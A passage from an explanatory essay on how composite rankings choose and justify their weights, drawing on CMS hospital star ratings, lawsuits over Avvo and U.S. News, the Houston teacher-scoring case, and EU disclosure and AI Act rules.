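Most rating changes were by one star. On average across the simulations, 39 percent of five-star hospitals lost their fifth star, but only 8 percent fell to three stars or fewer. A patient can reasonably prefer a five-star hospital to a two-star one, but the difference between five stars and four is not a good reason to travel far.

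Barclay and colleagues acknowledge that CMS publishes detailed methods and code, but they could not find a public justification for the choices in the method or an account of the alternatives CMS had considered. Hospitals can use the published material to check that CMS calculated their stars correctly, but not to find out why safety should count for 22 percent.

In November 2025, CMS issued a payment rule for 2026 that limits hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety to four stars in the 2026 ratings. From 2027, such hospitals lose a star, whatever their total. No weight in an average could do this, because good results elsewhere can always make up for a bad one. But a hospital just below the new cut-off can lose a star because of a small difference in one of eight equally weighted indicators.

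## Courts and legislation: who answers for a ranking's weights

A hospital that wants safety to count for more than 22 percent of its star rating can write to CMS, and a law school can withdraw from the U.S. News ranking, as Yale did. Neither can expect much from a lawsuit over the weights. American judges have treated private ratings as opinions, which the First Amendment protects. Courts have been more receptive to cases where somebody supplied false data or where a public employer relied on a score that its staff could not check.

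### A lawyer rated 5.5 out of 10

The website Avvo scores American lawyers from 1 to 10, based on facts such as their experience, references and disciplinary records. John Henry Browne, who had practised for 35 years, got 5.5. In 2007, he and another lawyer sued Avvo, arguing that the scores were inaccurate and would mislead clients. As evidence, they pointed out that Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had a lower score than Avvo's chief executive.

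In *Browne v. Avvo Inc* (2007), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed a lawsuit over Avvo's ratings of lawyers. Judge Robert Lasnik considered whether readers would take a rating as a statement of fact and whether anyone could prove it true or false. Avvo's website described its ratings as assessments, and Lasnik found no objective standard for measuring a lawyer's ability. He concluded that the First Amendment protected the rating because it was "virtually impossible to prove wrong".

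The weights were central to this reasoning. Avvo kept them secret, but Lasnik thought any reasonable person would understand that two reviewers could weight the same facts differently and arrive at very different scores. The arbitrariness that critics of rankings complain about helped Avvo win this case.

Browne's claim under Washington's consumer protection law also failed, partly because the lost fees were too remote from anything Avvo had done. Lasnik noted that it would be hard to divide the damages among Avvo, the suppliers of incorrect data and rival lawyers who had manipulated the rating system.

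### Whether learned weights are opinions too

In *Avvo Wins Big in Ratings Lawsuit*, Goldman, a law professor, reads the ruling as protecting ratings even if an automated algorithm generates them. But as Lasnik described Avvo's system, its weights expressed the company's own views about what mattered. CMS's learned weights gave one composite of complications about 92 percent of a hospital's safety score, though nobody at CMS thought it deserved that much. A rating with learned weights is the publisher's opinion only in the looser sense that the publisher chose the method and stands by the result.

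The argument that nobody can prove a rating wrong also depends on the target the weights are fitted to. Suppose a website fitted its weights to trial results and announced that a certain lawyer wins 55 percent of comparable cases. Over 100 such cases, the number of wins would have a standard error of about 5, so 75 wins would be strong evidence that the figure was wrong. Browne could never have had such evidence against a rating of 5.5. Ratings whose weights are fitted to a reputation survey, or inferred by a latent variable model, can't be tested this way, so Lasnik's reasoning applies more easily to them.

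A publisher can call its ratings objective and still have them protected as opinion. In *Davis v. Avvo, Inc.* (2018), a New York lawyer alleged that lawyers who paid Avvo got higher scores than similarly qualified lawyers who didn't. ABA Journal's *Avvo's lawyer ratings are protected by the First Amendment* reports that Judge John Koeltl, without deciding whether this was true, held that the ratings were opinions even though Avvo described them as objectively calculated. That seems too generous to Avvo. How much experience should count is a matter of opinion, but whether a payment raises a score is a question of fact that anyone with the code could settle.

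### San Francisco's dispute with U.S. News

The U.S. News hospital rankings are separate from the government's star ratings. In a June 2023 letter, *Concerns with U.S. News & World Report Hospital Rankings*, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, objected that the children's hospital ranking gave 19 points for treating cystic fibrosis and one for treating sickle cell disease. Cystic fibrosis affects 1 in 3,500 white Americans and 1 in 17,000 Black Americans, while sickle cell disease affects 1 in 365 Black newborns and very few white ones.

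If a million newborns included 500,000 white and 140,000 Black children, these rates would imply about 150 cases of cystic fibrosis and 380 of sickle cell disease in the two groups. Cystic fibrosis, the rarer disease, has 19 times the weight of sickle cell disease. U.S. News may have had a good reason, such as better data on cystic fibrosis. The ratio of effective weights may also have been higher or lower than 19 to 1, depending on how much hospitals differed on each indicator. But a reader who sees only the points can't tell whether anyone considered this.

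Chiu's letter asked U.S. News for evidence that it was "the global authority in hospital rankings", as it had called itself. California law lets city attorneys ask companies to substantiate factual claims in their advertising. Chiu did not claim that the weight itself was illegal. He also asked who had set the ranking's method, at U.S. News or at RTI International, the research institute that works with it. Hospitals pay to display a "Best Hospitals" badge, and one had paid $42,000 for a year. Chiu's third demand concerned these payments, which U.S. News did not disclose to readers.

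U.S. News replied that the letter infringed its freedom of expression. Lagasse, the editor of Healthcare Finance News, reported that summer that the publisher had announced 18 changes to its hospital method after criticism from medical experts. In January 2024 Chiu issued two subpoenas, and in one he again asked for the basis of the 19-fold weight. U.S. News sued to block them. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which filed a brief in the case, says the suit rests on the First Amendment. Caution about such demands is justified, because an official who can make editors justify their weights could also harass a newspaper that ranks the city's own services badly.

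In *U.S. News & World Report v. Chiu* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the suit without reaching that question. It found the suit premature because only a state court could enforce the subpoenas against U.S. News, and Chiu had not yet asked one to. U.S. News appealed, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, but the two sides settled in April 2025.

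The settlement requires U.S. News to state on its hospital ranking pages that it may earn revenue from some hospitals, and to explain how. U.S. News also agreed to publish an article by Chiu criticising its method. SFist's *SF City Attorney David Chiu Prompts US News to Disclose When Hospitals* (2025) says that U.S. News will disclose which hospitals pay, but the terms in the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney reaches settlement with U.S. News & World Report* (2025) require only the general statement. Those terms, reached after nearly two years, don't mention weights or require U.S. News to explain the 19 points.

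### The Houston teachers

Houston's public schools used a score to decide which teachers to dismiss. From 2011 the district licensed a statistical model from the software company SAS, which compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average. The result was divided by its standard error to give an index, and the district rated teachers ineffective if their index was −2 or below. Student performance, measured with this model where possible, made up half of a teacher's appraisal at first and 30 percent later. The appraisal combined a learned score with an assigned weight, much as the old hospital ratings did.

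The district wanted at least 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective to leave, but only 20 to 25 percent of them left each year. A teacher who scored −2.01 was in danger of losing their job, while one who scored −1.99 was not. The scores were measured in standard errors, so if the standard error was 2 points, the two teachers differed by 0.04 of a point.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas decided which of the teachers' claims could go to trial.

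| Teachers' claim | Ruling |
|---|---|
| They could not check their scores before losing their jobs | Could go to trial |
| The scores had no rational connection with effective teaching | District won |
| The system was too vague to show teachers how to do better | District won |
| Supervisors had to bring their own ratings into line with the scores | District won |

The teachers' contracts gave them a property interest in their jobs, and under the Fourteenth Amendment a government can't take property without a fair procedure. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which never audited the scores. The teachers' expert had more access than any teacher would get and still couldn't reproduce the scores. Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over a drug test after their samples had been destroyed. The controllers had a right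 to test the samples themselves, and Smith thought teachers similarly needed a way to test their scores.

The district had also told teachers that it wouldn't recalculate an individual score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change other teachers' results. Smith wrote of the model's "house-of-cards fragility". Since every score depended on all the others, teachers would need data on the whole system to check their own scores, and that data would be hard to provide without exposing students' records.

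The ruling let SAS keep its trade secrets. Smith wrote that if a public body makes such serious decisions with an algorithm that nobody may examine, the remedy is to end the policy rather than expose the trade secrets. The case settled that October. According to the American Federation of Teachers in *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not test the scores independently, and paid $237,000 towards legal costs.

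The teachers won a right to check the arithmetic, but the ruling did not entitle them to a good model. Smith accepted for the sake of argument that the model might be biased and erratic, but held that governments may use "blunt tools". CMS's old hospital ratings would probably have met Smith's standard because CMS published the code, even though the safety weights made little sense. The teachers' challenge would not work against the NCAA's secret basketball model, because the NCAA is a private association and a team has no property right to a place in the tournament.

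### False data and bad weights

Supplying false data to a ranking can be a crime. In November 2021 a federal jury convicted Moshe Porat, the former dean of Temple University's business school, of wire fraud and conspiracy. Under Porat, the school gave U.S. News false figures on its online MBA, including the share of new students who had taken the standard admissions test. U.S. News ranked the programme first for four years in a row. The judge sentenced Porat to 14 months in prison and fined him $250,000.

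In 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia University, showed that several of the figures the university had given U.S. News were implausible. Columbia admitted to errors, and its rank fell from 2nd to 18th. In 2025 it agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students, without admitting wrongdoing.

Both cases concerned numbers that anyone with the records could show to be false, and people who had paid tuition after relying on them. A published weight is neither true nor false, and it doesn't deceive anyone who reads the method. A dean may be committing fraud by reporting 19 students in a class of 25, but an editor's decision to reward classes of 19 over classes of 20 is a judgement, even if it affects far more students.

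The difference makes sense as a rule about lying, but if a disclosed weight leads hospitals to neglect sickle cell disease, the patients have no obvious claim against the publisher. They might have one against an organisation that acts on the ranking. American employers, for example, can be liable for a neutral-looking hiring criterion that excludes far more people of one race and has no good business justification.

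### European rules on disclosure

Since July 2020, EU Regulation 2019/1150 has required online marketplaces, booking sites and similar platforms to tell the businesses they list which main parameters determine their ranking and why some matter more than others. Search engines have a similar duty. Neither platforms nor search engines have to publish their algorithms or give percentages, so a hotel may learn that price matters more than reviews but not by how much. The regulation also leaves open whether importance means stated or effective weight.

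National authorities did little to enforce the regulation at first. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* reports that the Italian regulator ordered the marketplace Refurbed to change its terms in November 2025, and that Booking changed its terms by a French deadline in January 2026.

The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the P2B Regulation among the laws that a large package of proposed amendments would repeal. Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* describes the repeals as a consolidation that moves rules elsewhere, and the Digital Services Act already requires many platforms to explain their recommendations in similar terms. But Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, warns that the Digital Markets Act uses definitions from the regulation, so legislators would have to amend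 that act first.

On October 21, 2026, the member states agreed their position on the package (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament had not yet adopted one (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), and Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026) expects it to do so in February 2027. The disclosure duty remains in force until Parliament and the member states agree.

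A university ranking's publisher isn't a platform of this kind, because it doesn't arrange sales between businesses and consumers. The closest European law to one on composite rankings covers ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance indicators. Regulation 2024/3005, with a starting date of July 2, 2026, requires firms that sell these ratings to get authorisation and publish their methods. If a firm combines the three categories into one score, it must disclose each category's weight and explain how it chose the weights. Firms must also let a company point out factual errors before they first rate it.

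These rules give a rated company much more than Browne or the children's hospitals had. But the regulation bars the authorities from interfering with the content or methods of ratings. A company can make the rating firm reveal that governance counts for 60 percent, but no authority can order the firm to lower that weight to 40.

### Whether a fitted ranking is an AI system

The EU's AI Act separates assigned from learned weights more explicitly than any of these laws. Its definition of an AI system covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Recital 12, in the act's preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", so a spreadsheet that applies an editor's percentages is not an AI system under the act, however many people it affects.

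Regression is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe supervised learning as learning a mapping from examples paired with correct outputs, then applying it to new cases. A regression that learns weights from past games fits that description. But the Commission excludes methods "such as linear or logistic regression" from the definition because, it says, they do not go beyond basic data processing. It treats a method's long use as one sign that it falls into this category. The Commission then defines basic data processing as involving no learning or modelling at any stage, which can't be true of regression.

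The passage on regression is also ambiguous. It concerns systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, and a ranking formula does neither. The most natural reading is still that the Commission wanted to exclude ordinary regression, and the table follows that reading.

| Ranking | Likely status under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Score with assigned weights | Outside |
| Weights from linear or logistic regression | Probably outside |
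| Weights from a ranking support vector machine | Probably inside, as supervised learning |
| Loadings from a latent variable model | Unclear: the technique resembles unsupervised learning but is decades old |
| The NCAA's basketball model | Inside, if someone used it in the EU |

This classification can treat identical formulas differently. The hiring committee in the earlier example could announce weights of 80 and 20 percent, or get the same weights from a support vector machine required to give experience at least 20 percent. Applicants would get the same scores either way, but only the second formula would likely count as the product of an AI system. U.S. News assigns its weights but uses a regression to predict graduation rates, so even its rules don't come entirely from people.

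Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic in the draft guidelines' examples, but predicted that companies would welcome the possible exclusion of regression. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) is equally critical. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what counts as an AI system.

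Whether a ranking counts as AI matters little in most cases, because the Commission says that the act imposes no duties on the vast majority of AI systems. The strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, which include some in employment and education. A system like Houston's would probably be high-risk if it counted as AI, while a published list of universities would not. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties. Those for stand-alone systems now start on December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers employment and education.

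### The argument that nobody chose the weights

The AI Act's definition depends on whether people alone wrote the rules. Some defenders of learned weights draw a moral conclusion from the same distinction. When Rory McIlroy defended the new golf ranking as "pure numbers", the suggestion was that a golfer had nobody to complain about. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. People answer for a weight only if they chose it.
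2. When an algorithm learns a weight, nobody chooses it, because the data determine it.
3. Nobody who compiles a ranking is responsible for what the data turn out to be.
4. So nobody answers for an unfair result that comes from a learned weight.

People often have to answer for outcomes they didn't choose one by one. An employer who dismisses people by drawing names from a hat still has to justify that method. The Houston district had to defend its use of teachers' scores in court, although it neither chose the scores nor knew how SAS calculated them.

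The second premise is true in a narrow sense, since nobody at CMS typed in a loading of 0.90. But the data determine the weights only after people have fixed everything else:

$$\hat{w} = A(\text{target},\ \text{data},\ \text{indicators},\ \text{constraints})$$

The Houston school district chose growth on standardised tests as the target, and SAS designed the algorithm. Under that target, a teacher who made students curious but didn't raise their test scores would look ineffective whatever the algorithm did with the data.

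The choice of data matters just as much. OWGR decided not to count LIV events, so its regression had little data on some of the world's best golfers. In Dawes's Oregon study, the faculty rated only the students they felt comfortable rating. So the third premise is also false, at least where the compiler or its client decided what to record.

Indicators and constraints can determine a weight almost completely. When the hiring committee's support vector machine was constrained to a weight of at least 10 percent for experience, the fitted weight was exactly 10 percent. Someone also has to decide when to refit the weights. CMS re-estimated its loadings for each edition, so they could jump between periods. It could have fixed them for several years so that hospitals knew what counted.

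Judge Smith wrote that "Algorithms are human creations", and people also decide how to use the results. SAS supplied a number with a standard error. The district turned it into a cut-off, made it count for half of an appraisal and set a target for dismissals.

An auditor with the code and data can measure how much each choice mattered by changing it, refitting the weights and comparing the results. In the hospital ratings, such a test showed that one indicator dominated the safety score because of the adjustment for volume, so a hospital harmed by this would know to question the people who chose that adjustment.

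But the test can miss a joint cause. In the evening college example, the algorithm could shift the penalty between years of study and internships, so removing either indicator alone might hardly change the ranking. The auditor has to remove them together as well as one at a time.

Part of the argument still holds. An editor who gives one disease 19 points and another 1 knows the ratio when assigning them. The people who designed the hospital model probably didn't foresee that one indicator would dominate the safety score, so they deserve less blame for the first edition in which it did. But they still had to explain and correct the weight, and keeping the loadings after seeing them was also a choice.

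### When many people contribute

A more troubling worry is that too many people share responsibility. In Houston, the state gave the tests, SAS wrote the model, the district set the weights and cut-offs, and principals recommended dismissals. A teacher who complained could hear from the district that the calculation belonged to SAS, and from SAS that the code was a trade secret. Both answers could be true, and the teacher would still not know whether the score was right. Education Week (2017) reports that the district was no more able to verify the scores than the teachers were.

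Assigned weights can have the same problem. Chiu had to ask whether U.S. News or RTI had set the hospital ranking's method, and an average over a panel of 400 experts is not any one person's opinion. The problem is worse with learned weights because the contributors do different jobs and may never meet. The person who collected the data may not know the target, and the person who chose the target may not understand the algorithm, though each decision can be reasonable by itself.

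One solution is to make a single body answer for a score, whoever else contributed to it. The Houston ruling put that duty on the school district, which had used the score. The teachers didn't have to prove which line of SAS's code was wrong or who had written it, because the district couldn't dismiss people over a number they couldn't check. This approach also gives the body using a score a reason to demand better terms from its supplier.

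In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German firm that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. The court held that if a bank relies heavily on the score, producing it already counts as an automated decision under data protection law. The firm therefore can't avoid that law by saying that the bank made the decision. The ruling protects individuals, so a university or a hospital couldn't invoke it.

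The duty is harder to place on the users of a published ranking, because thousands of students, insurers and governments may each rely on it a little, and none of them controls the weights. The publisher controls the weights, even if it bought the data and hired someone else to fit the model, and it earns money from the ranking. The publisher is therefore the natural party to answer for the weights, but American law rarely requires it to.
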